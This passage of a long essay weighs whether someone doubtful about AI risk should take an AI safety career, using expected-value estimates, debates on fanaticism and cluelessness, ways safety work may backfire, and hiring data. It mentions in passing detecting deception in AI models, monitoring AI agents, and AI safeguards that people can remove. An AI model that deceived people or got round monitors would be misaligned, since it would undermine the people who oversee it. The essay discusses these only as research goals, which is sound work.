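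Airlines can also count engine failures over millions of flights, and geologists can date old craters, but there is no such record for AI catastrophe. One reader told Lewis that people worry about Pascal's mugging when a probability is both tiny and very uncertain. If you multiply five guesses and each is ten times too high, the answer is 100,000 times too high. Correcting for that would reduce the doubter's 2,000 lives to a fiftieth of a life. Another reader thought that even a one-in-a-trillion chance could be worth acting on if good evidence supported it, as it might for an asteroid programme.

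Lewis agrees that weak evidence matters, but he would account for it by lowering the estimate, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, and then taking the lower estimate at face value. This seems right, though the result depends on how much the doubter trusts the original figure. If the figure is equally likely to be correct or 100,000 times too high, the average is still about 1,000 lives. If it has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being correct, the average falls to about two lives, and the donor does far more good.

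### A mugging without magic

The mugger's talk of magic makes him easy to dismiss. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour shows that a mugger can make the same kind of argument by appealing to research on existential risk instead. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret group is about to release a disease that will kill everyone. According to the stranger, the brewery that makes the descendant's beer also develops vaccines and needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill and finish one in time, so buying the stranger a pint would save humanity.

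Pascal gives the plot a one-in-a-billion chance of being real and, if it is real, gives the brewery story a one-in-a-million chance of being true. The chance that both are true is therefore one in a quadrillion. But the stranger has brought academic papers which suggest that 10 quadrillion people could live on Earth before it becomes uninhabitable, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that there is a 99% chance that humanity will die out early for some other reason. The pint still saves a tenth of a life in expectation, which is excellent value for £2, so he buys it.

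The mugger then warns Pascal that he will face the same problem for the rest of his life. If Pascal drives to one shop, he might crash into a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that he can invent an equally silly story about the other shop, so the risks cancel out. The mugger answers that they are unlikely to cancel exactly, and with so many lives at stake, even the smallest difference should decide which shop Pascal chooses.

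Balfour's argument depends on the figure of 10 quadrillion. If Pascal counted only people now alive, the pint would save about eight millionths of a life, and he would do some 60 times as much good by giving the £2 to GiveWell's recommended charities. The argument is therefore a serious problem for someone who justifies safety work by the size of the future, however small the probability, but it does little to weaken the estimate of 2,000 lives.

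*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) argues that Pascal can ignore a tiny chance of a great reward if there are many similar possible rewards, which nobody has mentioned, for doing the opposite. For all Pascal knows, some other stranger will reward him for keeping his wallet. Balfour's mugger would repeat that the two sides won't cancel exactly, but Pascal has no idea which is greater. A safety researcher should be able to judge this better than Pascal can. If someone invents a way to detect deception in AI models, we can at least say how it might prevent a catastrophe, and check whether it works on the models we have.

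### Should tiny probabilities count at all?

In philosophy, "fanaticism" is the view that any chance of success, however small, can be better than a guaranteed modest benefit if the prize is big enough. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues for this view. In Wilkinson's example, you can give $2,000 to a malaria charity and save one life for certain, or you can fund research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research might make infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future, and Wilkinson thinks it is the better choice even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. He admits that this sounds absurd, but argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to worse conclusions.

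*Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introduction by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, explains why with a story about the devil. You have one year to live, and he offers you a 99.9% chance of ten happy years and a 0.1% chance of immediate death. You accept. He then offers a hundred years for another 0.1% cut in your chances, then a thousand for another, and so on. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 of them, your chance of survival is below one in 10²¹, although you could have stopped after ten trades with a 99% chance of ten billion years. To avoid this, you must at some point refuse to give up even a small amount of probability, however large the prize.

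Another of Kosonen's arguments involves a distant planet that we can't affect. In a small version of it, we can save one life on Earth for certain or take a 10% chance of saving 11. The planet has a 10% chance of containing no happy lives, and a 9% chance each of containing one, two and so on up to ten. The gamble happens to succeed in exactly the case where the planet has none. Adding Earth and the planet together gives these chances:

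| Total happy lives | 1 | Each number from 2 to 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save one life for certain | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Take the gamble | 9% | 9% | 10% |

The gamble is better because it only moves one percentage point of probability from the worst total to the best. If events on a planet we can't affect shouldn't influence our choice, we should also prefer the gamble when we think only about Earth. With a long enough list of possibilities for that planet, the same reasoning supports taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving slightly more than a trillion people.

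Wilkinson gives a similar case about the Bronze Age cities of the Indus Valley. Someone who rejects fanaticism may have to prefer the gamble while unsure how well life went there, even though they know they would stop preferring it no matter what archaeologists found. These arguments are hard to answer, but they aren't conclusive. Kosonen points out that some of the principles behind them contradict each other when a gamble has infinitely many possible outcomes.

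Fanaticism is also a bad practical guide. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* explains that nobody can be completely sure infinite value is impossible, so a fanatic should spend their whole life pursuing tiny chances of it. That pursuit might lead them to positronium or to religion, as in Pascal's wager, rather than to AI safety.

The obvious alternative is to ignore very small probabilities. The philosopher Bradley Monton recommends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), whatever the stakes, and Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in 1714. Monton's reason is that we only live once. Long shots are worthwhile on average over a huge number of attempts, and nobody lives long enough to make that many. Wilkinson replies that the state of the world depends on countless people's choices, and that if all of them take good long shots, some will succeed. This reply works well for medical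 research, where thousands of projects can succeed or fail separately. It works less well for AI safety, because if AI turns out to be harmless, everyone in the field will have worked on a problem that didn't exist.

But Monton's rule has trouble with ordinary gambles. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022), which aims to repair the rule, describes a game that picks a whole number at random from −1 to two million and pays you that many dollars. Each result has a chance of less than one in a million, so someone who ignores chances that small would ignore every result and see no value in a game that pays about a million dollars on average. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule either brings back fanaticism or gives people circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

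Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory has at least one of three unpleasant results. It must sometimes favor giving up a sure thing of any size for a minute chance of more, or favor passing up a gain of any size to avoid a tiny extra risk, or allow someone to prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should take a middle position, on which reason doesn't require you to accept such long shots or to refuse them. That seems a sensible attitude to a career with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success. If the chance is one in four million, a doubter who counts only people now alive first needs to know whether that is small enough to ignore.

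### One person's chance or everyone's?

Suppose the threshold for ignoring a chance is one in a million, and 3,000 people are thinking of joining the field, enough to double it. On the doubter's guesses, they would together have a one-in-2,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which would save about 4 million lives in expectation. Hardly anyone would call that chance too small to matter. But each person's own chance is below one in a million, so if they all apply the threshold individually, none of them will join.

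Lewis finds the same problem in crossing the road. By his rough estimate, someone in Britain who doesn't look both ways has about an eight-in-a-million chance of serious injury each time. That may seem negligible for one crossing, but it adds up to about one in five over 80 years of daily crossings. He therefore relaxes his own test, so that a chance counts if it reaches one in a million under at least one reasonable way of dividing up the activity. Without something like this, the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of how to divide it. A single day of safety work has perhaps a one-in-40-billion chance of mattering, so a threshold applied to single days would rule out the work each day, even for someone whose whole career easily passed.

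Considering people as a group doesn't strengthen the case for paying the mugger. If a million people paid him, he would be no more likely to have magic powers, because he either has them or he doesn't. Extra safety researchers do improve the group's chances, even if each adds less than the one before, because they can find different faults and check each other's work.

Grouping people together also doesn't make any one person's contribution larger. If the other 2,999 people join anyway, the last one adds only about one in eight million to the chance of success, and can't take credit for the 4 million lives. It makes sense to consider the group's contribution when deciding whether an effort is worth taking seriously, and your own when deciding whether to join it.

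Voting is a familiar example of acting on a small chance. Lewis cites early estimates that put the chance of casting the deciding vote between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters. In a close election with 40 million voters, that could be one in four million, the same as the doubter's chance of preventing a catastrophe. If everyone ignored such chances, nobody would vote in order to change the result. But voting takes an hour, while a career takes tens of thousands of hours that could do a lot of good elsewhere. So a person can vote at those odds and still decline the career because they have a better alternative.

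Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* argues that we should judge each choice as part of a longer series. Over a long enough series, nearly everyone would rather always pick the option with the highest expected value, because good and bad luck would even out. This argument is strong for a donor who chooses between charities every year, but weaker for someone with one career and a one-in-four-million chance, because that person's luck won't even out within their lifetime.

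### Wanting to have made the difference

Many people would still rather teach children or treat patients, because they want to know that they helped somebody. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) argues that this wish can conflict with benevolence, the desire for the world to be better, whoever improves it. The conflict arises when people would accept a smaller expected difference from their own work to avoid the risk of making none or doing harm.

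For example, suppose 100 people will live if a coin lands heads and die if it lands tails. You can swap the two results, and doing so will certainly save one extra person. The swap is clearly better for the world, since the 100 have the same chance as before and somebody else lives. But if you swap and the coin lands heads, you will have caused 99 more deaths than if you had left it alone. Someone who cares enough about avoiding that would refuse the swap, and the extra person would die.

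Greaves and colleagues also find that people who hate the thought of having made no difference can defeat their own purposes as a group. Suppose 1,000 of them can each save one life for certain or take a separate 1% chance of saving 200. If they all play safe, they save 1,000 people. If they all gamble, they save 2,000 on average and have about a 93% chance of saving more than 1,000. But each gambler will probably save nobody, so they will all play safe.

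A person who most wants to avoid terrible outcomes has an extra reason to reduce the chance that everyone dies, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance even though the house will probably never burn down. A one-in-four-million chance of making the difference looks worse than its expected value only to someone who wants to have made that difference personally.

That wish isn't shameful, and nobody has to choose a career by benevolence alone. Someone who would be miserable without visible results will probably do poor work and leave early, which also lowers *q*. Visible results are useful even to people who don't care about credit. A teacher finds out within a year whether the class can read, and can try something else if it can't. A safety researcher might spend decades on a method that would never have worked, and find out too late to change course.

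## Does the case depend on the far future, and could the work do harm?

The estimate that a doubter's career could save 2,000 lives counted only people alive now and assumed that safety work makes AI safer. Many people in the field think that leaving out future people excludes nearly everyone who matters. Some critics think safety work might do more harm than good. If it does, counting future people makes the harm larger.

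### How future generations raise the stakes

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom estimates how many people could live if humans settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He puts the number of stars there at about 10 trillion and supposes that each could support 10 billion people, for a total of 10²³. On these figures, each second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean the loss of more than 10 trillion possible lives.

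Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would destroy. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

On these figures, the doubter's one-in-four-million chance of preventing a catastrophe is worth 25 quadrillion lives, even if we count only one generation of settlers. But a one-in-a-trillion chance would still be worth 100 billion lives, so anyone who distrusts tiny chances of enormous rewards should distrust these figures too.

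### Would humanity survive long enough?

These numbers also depend on humanity lasting a very long time if it avoids this one catastrophe. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the more worried people are about present risks, the less reason they have to expect such a long future.

Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, for ever. If we survive this century, we get the rest of it and, on average, four more, so survival is worth five centuries of human life. If the risk is 2% per century, survival is worth 50. Now suppose someone halves the risk for this century only:

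20% to 10%: 0.10 × 5 centuries = half a century

2% to 1%: 0.01 × 50 centuries = half a century

Halving the risk is worth the same in both worlds, because people who escape this century's disaster in the more dangerous world will probably die in another one soon afterwards. On this model, even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life, which is a great deal but far below Bostrom's numbers.

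The table applies this reasoning to two doubters, who both put the risk from AI at 1%. One thinks doubling the safety field would remove 5% of that risk, and the other thinks 0.05%. The table assumes 10 billion people live in each future century.

| People counted | Lives saved by one career, at 5% | Lives saved by one career, at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Only those alive now | 2,000 | 20 |
| Future people too, if the later risk is 20% per century | 12,000 | 120 |
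| Future people too, if the later risk is 0.1% per century | 2.5 million | 25,000 |

Someone who donates $1 million saves about 200 people. The more hopeful doubter does better than that in every row, so their case for safety work doesn't depend on the far future. The other doubter should donate unless they count future people and also expect the later risk to be low. (This assumes that saving a child from malaria has no lasting effect on the size of the population, which is far from certain.)

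The usual reply to Thorstad is that the danger won't last. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they have the power to destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to control it. By Thorstad's calculation, if the 20% risk lasts for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, the same reduction is worth only a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares this to having a 20% chance of dying each day. Someone who faces that danger for a weekend should do everything they can to survive it, but someone who faces it for a year will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time they have.

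Thorstad doubts that the danger will be so brief. Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad finds this too vague to justify expecting a huge fall in risk. He also examines an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk nearly disappears. That model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas rogue AI and engineered diseases come from new technology. Countries also tend to leave others to pay for global safety.

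A safe superintelligence might end the dangerous period by managing all the other risks. Thorstad leaves this possibility aside, and in an earlier version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he claims only that the arguments that don't appeal to AI are too weak. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has written about AI for many years, gives a reason to doubt the argument that does. He argues in *Which Future?* (2026) that civilisation must keep solving the problem of safety, because each advance in understanding brings new dangers, and that even AI systems that replaced us would have to worry about their own successors.

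Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can't rely on it to make the future safe. But nobody has to be confident that the danger will be brief. A person who gives Sagan's story a one-in-ten chance, and otherwise expects the 20% risk to continue forever, gets an expected value of 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 1.7 centuries. That is 17 times the value without Sagan's story, but still far too little to settle every career choice.

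### If only people now alive count

Many people don't think anyone is harmed by never being born. On this view, extinction is bad because of what it does to people who already exist. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that, on this view, if extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person, preventing it would be "a very important but not completely dominating concern". Preventing extinction would be comparable to fighting poverty or disease, and people would have to work out where they could contribute most.

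His later paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), argues that people now alive also have a lot to lose from delay, because superintelligence might cure ageing. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, the average person would live for about another 1,400 years instead of 40. Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it now, rather than never, raises life expectancy if

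(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave the average person only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%. The calculation also ignores the option of waiting. When Bostrom includes it, he finds that waiting can be worthwhile if the risk is high and safety is improving, but usually for less than ten years.

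About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all these deaths, a year's delay helps living people only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at 1% and counts only living people would have to believe that a year of extra safety work could remove more than three quarters of that risk to support the delay. Someone who agrees about the 1% but also counts future generations might think the delay well worth it. Both could support research that makes AI safer without slowing it down, but disagree about whether to spend a career campaigning for a long pause.

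The doubter has less reason to hurry if they also doubt that AI will cure ageing. If the chance of a cure is one in ten, the year's delay needs to lower the risk by just 0.075 points to be worthwhile.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for considering only people alive today, which he finds very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. Bostrom acknowledges this limit and leaves future generations for later work. A commenter on a forum post about *Optimal timing for superintelligence* objected that living people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, because they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. That seems right, since plenty of parents would turn down a one-in-ten chance of living for 1,400 years if it came with a nine-in-ten chance that their children died tomorrow.

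### How safety work can backfire

People worried about AI have sometimes helped to build it. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* cites Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI millions of dollars in its early days and may have increased the risk by doing so. Nielsen attended the meeting that founded OpenAI in 2015 but declined to be involved further because he feared the long-run effects might be terrible. His earlier book about neural networks helped draw Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, into the field. We can't tell how much harm the grant did, if any, without knowing how fast AI would have advanced if OpenAI had had less money or had never existed.

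Safety research can also make AI more useful and so speed up its development. Nielsen argues that nearly all the research AI companies do on alignment also serves their business, because customers want systems that do as they're told and don't embarrass anyone. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano has defended the technique's effect on risk, but Nielsen is unconvinced. He thinks a well-behaved AI system can still speed up the discovery of dangerous technologies, and that people can easily remove its safeguards. He compares making AI safe to trying to make matches safe. Societies control fire mainly with building materials, inspections and alarms, and he thinks AI needs more protection of this kind.

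His argument is a good reason to ask whether companies would fund a piece of research even if nobody cared about catastrophe. If they would, an extra researcher may mostly be helping them sell their product sooner. The argument is weaker against research that companies have little reason to fund, such as looking for faults they would prefer not to find.

Safety work could also create false comfort. Replying to a comment on *Rethinking*, its author suggested that a growing number of researchers could make people feel safe even if the problem being studied had no solution. Better safety methods might also encourage developers to take more risks, as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches a similar conclusion about selfish developers. They would accept bigger gambles than is good for humanity, so giving them safer methods may not always reduce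 the total risk.

Political work can also go wrong. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another one when it mattered. Development might move to secret military projects or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced even more suddenly when it ended. He also mentions possible benefits. For example, even a failed campaign might persuade governments to spend more on safety. He doesn't give probabilities for any of these outcomes.

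A commenter on *When is AI safety research harmful* thought that stopping a research programme is often harder than starting one. Once people earn their living from a kind of research, it can be very hard to stop, especially if outsiders can't judge whether it's any good. Others think stopping is easier, so researchers should carry on when in doubt.

### When does the estimate turn negative?

A doubter can include these dangers in the estimate. Let *h* be the chance that a career backfires. Let *k* be the size of the harm if it does, compared with the benefit if it goes well. The 2,000 lives assumed that everything goes well, so the expected number is now

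2,000 × (1 − *h* − *hk*).

If the career has a 20% chance of backfiring, and the harm would be as large as the benefit (*k* = 1), it still saves an expected 1,200 lives. If the harm would be four times as large, the expected number is zero. The estimate turns negative when the chance of backfiring, *h*, is greater than 1/(1 + *k*), which is 50% if harm and benefit are equal, 20% if the harm is four times as large and 10% if it's nine times as large. If harm and benefit are equal, the career saves fewer people than the donor's 200 when the chance of backfiring is above 45%.

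The point at which a project's expected effect turns from good to harmful doesn't depend on the chance of catastrophe or on how many future people we count. Believing that trillions of lives are at stake therefore doesn't justify a project that will probably backfire.

Both *h* and *k* vary enormously between projects. Founding a leading AI company could make dangerous systems arrive months earlier, and the harm from that might far exceed any good one ordinary researcher could do. A researcher who tests existing models for hidden faults probably can't do much damage, because companies would have built the models anyway.

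People's confidence in their own projects is poor evidence for a low *h*. Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about decisions under deep uncertainty, said in an online Q&A that most early advocates of work on AI risk probably thought their efforts were robustly positive. If some of those efforts helped start the current AI race, similar confidence today shouldn't reassure us much.

### What if you can't tell?

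A doubter might say the chance of backfiring is anywhere from 5% to 60%. If the harm and benefit are equal in size, the career's expected effect could be anything from 1,800 lives saved to 400 lost. Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness.

Hilary Greaves distinguishes this worry from a more familiar one in *Cluelessness* (2016). If you help an old lady across the road, you slightly change when she and many other people get home, and so which children some of them conceive. One of those children's descendants might become a dictator. But refusing to help her is just as likely to produce a dictator, so you can ignore the possibility.

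The effects of malaria nets are harder to judge. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Foreign charities might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide healthcare. These arguments are about different things, so we can't assume that they cancel out, and it's unclear how to weigh them. Greaves notes that some people respond to this uncertainty by giving less, or nothing.

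Safety work has the same structure, since the reasons to think it prevents accidents aren't symmetrical with the reasons to think it speeds up AI. But cluelessness about the far future is no reason to prefer donating, because donors who buy malaria nets face the same problem.

Greaves explores the idea that a clueless person should use a set of probabilities instead of choosing one. Under one rule she considers, an option is acceptable unless some other option is better according to every probability in the set. The doubter may then either take the safety job or donate, because the job is better than donating if its chance of backfiring is 5% and worse if it's 60%. She also takes seriously the simpler answer of acting on a best guess.

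*Rethinking* recommends spreading effort across several moral outlooks and causes. It suggests that a person could do this by helping a community choose its causes better, by earning money and donating it widely, or by specialising in one cause while other people cover the rest.

One commenter objected that the post confused two positions. Thinking safety work is slightly more likely to help than to harm gives you some reason to put effort into it, but having no idea which is likelier gives you none. The author eventually accepted this and wrote that, on his own view, AI safety shouldn't get any weight. The objection is sound, because someone with no idea which is likelier has no more reason to spend a tenth of their effort on making AI safer than on making it more dangerous.

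Another commenter replied that it would be an extreme coincidence if doing nothing were best, and asked why anyone unsure about lowering the risk wouldn't try to raise it instead. This is a good answer to someone who thinks the effects exactly balance, but a clueless person doesn't claim to know that they do. The question may still help, because most people who call themselves clueless would be horrified by a job that raised the risk of extinction, which suggests that they do have an opinion about whether raising or lowering it is better.

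Spreading effort is also easier for a large funder than for one person. As another commenter pointed out, a funder achieves less with each extra million it gives to the same field, but one career adds too little to a field for this to matter much. Someone who divided a working life among five causes would probably not become very good at any of them.

Some philosophers suggest ignoring the effects we can't judge. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially, explains a version proposed by Kollin and colleagues. You set aside everyone for whom you can't tell which option is better, and decide by the effects on everyone else. This seems to favour malaria nets, since a net clearly helps the child who sleeps under it. But a commenter on *Bracketing cluelessness* pointed out that AI might soon kill the same child, so a donor can't simply leave AI out.

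DiGiovanni (2025) goes further in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. He argues that we can't conceive of many of the futures that matter, so people who give equal weight to everyone who will ever live can't say which strategy is best for the world overall. If he is right, this applies to nearly all attempts to do good, not just to AI safety. *The Learning Trap* describes the common practical reply that people who act on their best guesses do better than people who treat their options as impossible to compare. That is plausible when the results arrive soon enough to correct the guesses, but much less so when they arrive in a thousand years.

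### Is humanity's survival good?

Even work that certainly lowered the risk of extinction would be harmful on some moral views. *Rethinking* estimates that people slaughter 100 billion animals a year, mostly from factory farms. If humans settled other planets and took factory farming with them, the suffering could be enormous. Negative utilitarians, who think that only reducing suffering matters, might consider a long human future bad even if most people in it were happy.

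People might stop farming animals long before they settle other planets. Human extinction also wouldn't necessarily end suffering. One commenter on the post worried that a superintelligence might create or simulate suffering on a far larger scale than humans could. Someone who cares only about suffering may therefore have a strong reason to influence how AI develops, even if they don't mind whether humanity survives.

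A person could include these views in the estimate. Suppose they are 90% confident that a long future would be good and 10% confident that it would be bad. Preventing extinction then looks harmful if the future is more than nine times as bad on the pessimistic view as it is good on the optimistic one. But the two views may have no common unit of value, so "nine times" might be meaningless. This is the best argument for giving each view a share of one's effort, since a person can do that without comparing them on a single scale.

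Moral views differ much less about people alive today than about future people. Hardly any of them imply that killing eight billion people is acceptable, whatever they imply about the distant future. Someone who doubts the argument from the far future can therefore leave it out and still have a good reason to lower the risk, but they must then accept a smaller estimate of the benefit.

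## Which jobs make sense for a doubter, and how can the choice be tested?

A doubter can look for a job that would be worth doing even if AI never threatened humanity's survival. Some safety work is like this because it deals with problems people already have, such as hacking and disease. Other safety work is useful only if superintelligence arrives and is hard to control.

### How much value survives if the danger was never real?

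80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* covers careers from technical research and AI security to journalism, pandemic prevention and electoral politics. The table gives a rough judgement of what six kinds of job would achieve in each of three possible futures.

| Job | AI could cause an existential catastrophe | AI does serious harm, but people stay in control | AI stops improving |
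|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | Helps contain AI systems and stops people stealing them | Protects hospitals and banks from AI-assisted attacks | Protects them from ordinary attacks |
| Testing AI systems | May reveal dangerous behaviour before release | Finds products that deceive or endanger customers | Still useful for existing products |
| Public policy | Could restrict the most dangerous systems | Can deal with surveillance, fraud and lost jobs | Knowledge of government carries over to other subjects |
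| Biosecurity | Blocks one way of killing very large numbers of people | Makes AI-assisted attacks harder | Protects against natural diseases and human attackers |
| Journalism | Exposes careless companies and informs voters | Exposes ordinary abuses | The reporter can cover something else |
| Research on controlling superintelligence | Could matter more than anything else here | Little, unless the methods improve ordinary systems | Almost nothing |

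Biosecurity is probably the clearest example of a field that makes sense for a doubter. In *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (July 2026), 80,000 Hours announced that it would stop advertising senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because it thinks AI may transform the world within five years. It kept its biosecurity jobs, which it considers "robustly good" even if AI never makes biological attacks easier.

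Research on controlling superintelligence is at the other extreme. It might produce the most important discovery of the century or solve a problem that never comes up. In the second case, the researcher would have lost years of work but could still find another job, since other employers also need people who can run machine learning experiments.

Job titles can mislead, so a doubter should ask what they would do all week and whether anyone would still want it done if superintelligence never came. A policy adviser who spends ten years on a treaty to ban superintelligence has wasted most of that time if superintelligence is impossible. A researcher who works on monitoring AI agents is already useful, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

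A job that is useful in every future isn't necessarily the best choice. Suppose a security job lowers the risk of catastrophe a tenth as much as a research job does. For the doubter who puts the risk at 1% and thinks doubling the safety field would remove 5% of it, the research job saves 2,000 lives in expectation and the security job saves 200. To match the research job, the security job's ordinary benefits would have to be worth another 1,800 lives, and few jobs do that much good. But if doubling the field would remove only 0.05% of the risk, the research job saves 20 lives and the security job saves 2, so the ordinary benefits need to be worth only 18. An engineer who keeps hospitals' computers running for a whole career might do that much good. So jobs that are useful in every future suit people who think the risk is very low, or who doubt that research does much to reduce it.

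People also tend to pay for useful work, so someone else would probably do much of it anyway. A doubter may do more good in work with ordinary benefits that are hard to charge for, such as securing small hospitals, screening orders for synthetic DNA, or testing AI products independently of the companies that sell them.

### How hard is it to get in?

Safety organisations have few openings for beginners. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 jobs advertised by eight of these organisations on 17 June 2026. About four of the jobs (6%) were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had a senior title such as director or chief of staff. Nearly half did not indicate seniority, so the true share open to beginners may be higher. But among the 11 advertisements that stated a minimum amount of experience, the median was four years.

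In March 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* found that most AI-related jobs on its board were for people with one to nine years' experience. It sorted jobs differently from the other count, so we can't tell by comparing them whether the market has become harder for beginners. Neither count included many jobs for people with no experience.

Many people therefore try to enter through a fellowship, a temporary placement in which they do research with an experienced mentor. The best known is run by MATS, the training programme whose growth figures Hazem used. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 (5.7%) received offers. Policy was no easier to enter than technical research. Of those who applied for policy and strategy, 3.8% received an offer, compared with 6.4% of those who applied to do experiments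 on AI models, though many applied for both.

Language models scored the applications that passed a first check. For experimental work, the formula cut an applicant's research skill score by 40% if their experience was in a distant subject. A good biologist could be rejected because of their field, which is weak evidence of how well they would do after a year of practice.

Many other fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of published writing on hiring in the field. Zurek still expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026, a large number for a field of a few thousand. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety, but Zurek suspects that less prestigious programmes do worse.

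Employers complain of a shortage even though many people are applying, because the shortage is mostly of experienced people. Beginners need supervision, and organisations with too few senior researchers to provide it look for newcomers who can already work alone. Research managers are especially hard to find, and a good one doesn't have to be a great researcher. A doubter who has spent fifteen years managing engineers may therefore be more useful than a brilliant student, and has less to learn before starting.

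What employers want depends heavily on the job:

- **Security:** Nearly half of the AI company jobs on the 80,000 Hours board called for information security skills, but few programmes train people in AI security.
- **Policy:** Employers want people who know how government works, can write a clear memo and get on with people they disagree with. Someone who also understands the technology is particularly valuable. Many jobs require living in Washington or Brussels, and some require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree.
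- **Operations:** Jobs running an organisation's finances, hiring or events can attract hundreds of applicants, yet employers often find almost nobody suitable. They most need people who could run a whole department.
- **Grantmaking:** Only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide which AI safety projects to fund. Foundations struggle to hire more, and sometimes take people straight from graduate school.

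Zurek had been in the field for only four months and relied heavily on information from MATS and one large funder, so the account could be wrong in places. It is weakest on policy, where employers have published very little about the kind of people they need.

### Can you do good work on a problem you half believe in?

Acceptance rates describe the average applicant. Personal fit, meaning how well someone is likely to do in a job compared with others who might hold it, can matter much more. 80,000 Hours argues in its July announcement that fit usually depends on the type of work rather than the problem being worked on, because every field needs people to manage operations, plan and communicate. Someone who is good at running a hospital charity would probably be good at running a safety organisation too.

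But that person may care about the hospital and feel nothing about superintelligence. That isn't necessarily a problem, because many people work carefully to prevent things they don't expect to happen. A structural engineer doesn't think the bridge will fall down, and an auditor doesn't think most clients are thieves. But they have professional standards to meet and can usually tell whether they have done the job properly. A researcher working on systems that don't exist yet often can't, which must make it hard to keep going without a strong belief that the problem is real.

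Doubt can also make it harder to get hired. Zurek reports that safety organisations usually want senior staff who are experienced and committed to the cause, although they hire outsiders for jobs such as finance and law. A doubter could pretend to be more worried than they are, but would have to keep pretending at work every day, as Hyvärinen did in her course on AI safety. They would do better to apply for jobs where honest doubt is acceptable, or even useful. A person who tests AI models should be equally willing to report that a model is dangerous or harmless, and that may be easier for someone who doesn't know which to expect.

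In *Why you shouldn't build your career around existential risk*, Alexey Guzey says he thinks these careers are a bad idea even for believers. He repeats the writer Patrick MacKenzie's remark that you should give someone a problem as a project if you want it solved and as a job if you don't. A department created to deal with a problem will announce every year that it has made progress, that the problem is more urgent than ever and that the department needs more staff. People who have built careers on the danger from AI would lose them if the danger went away, so they have a strong reason not to notice if it does. Guzey makes an exception for an asteroid due to hit the Earth in ten years, because people would deal with it and move on.

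Guzey is right about the incentive, but many problems need people who work on them permanently. Cities employ firefighters year after year, and smallpox disappeared because thousands of people had the job of eradicating it. Even the asteroid in his example would probably be found by an astronomer who had spent a career looking for asteroids.

Guzey also thinks that talented people who work on existential risk could have cured diseases, advanced physics or made great art instead. That is a real loss, but he doesn't estimate it, so we can't tell from his essay whether it is larger than the benefit. He adds that worrying about AI may have made things worse, since Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky probably did more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of AGI. Yudkowsky's warnings helped inspire Altman to start OpenAI.

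For a doubter, the most useful part of Guzey's argument is the point about incentives, because it favours jobs that don't depend on the danger being real. A researcher on controlling superintelligence who decides that it isn't coming has to find another job, so they will probably take longer to reach that conclusion than a security engineer, who can keep working as usual.

### Will AI do the work first?

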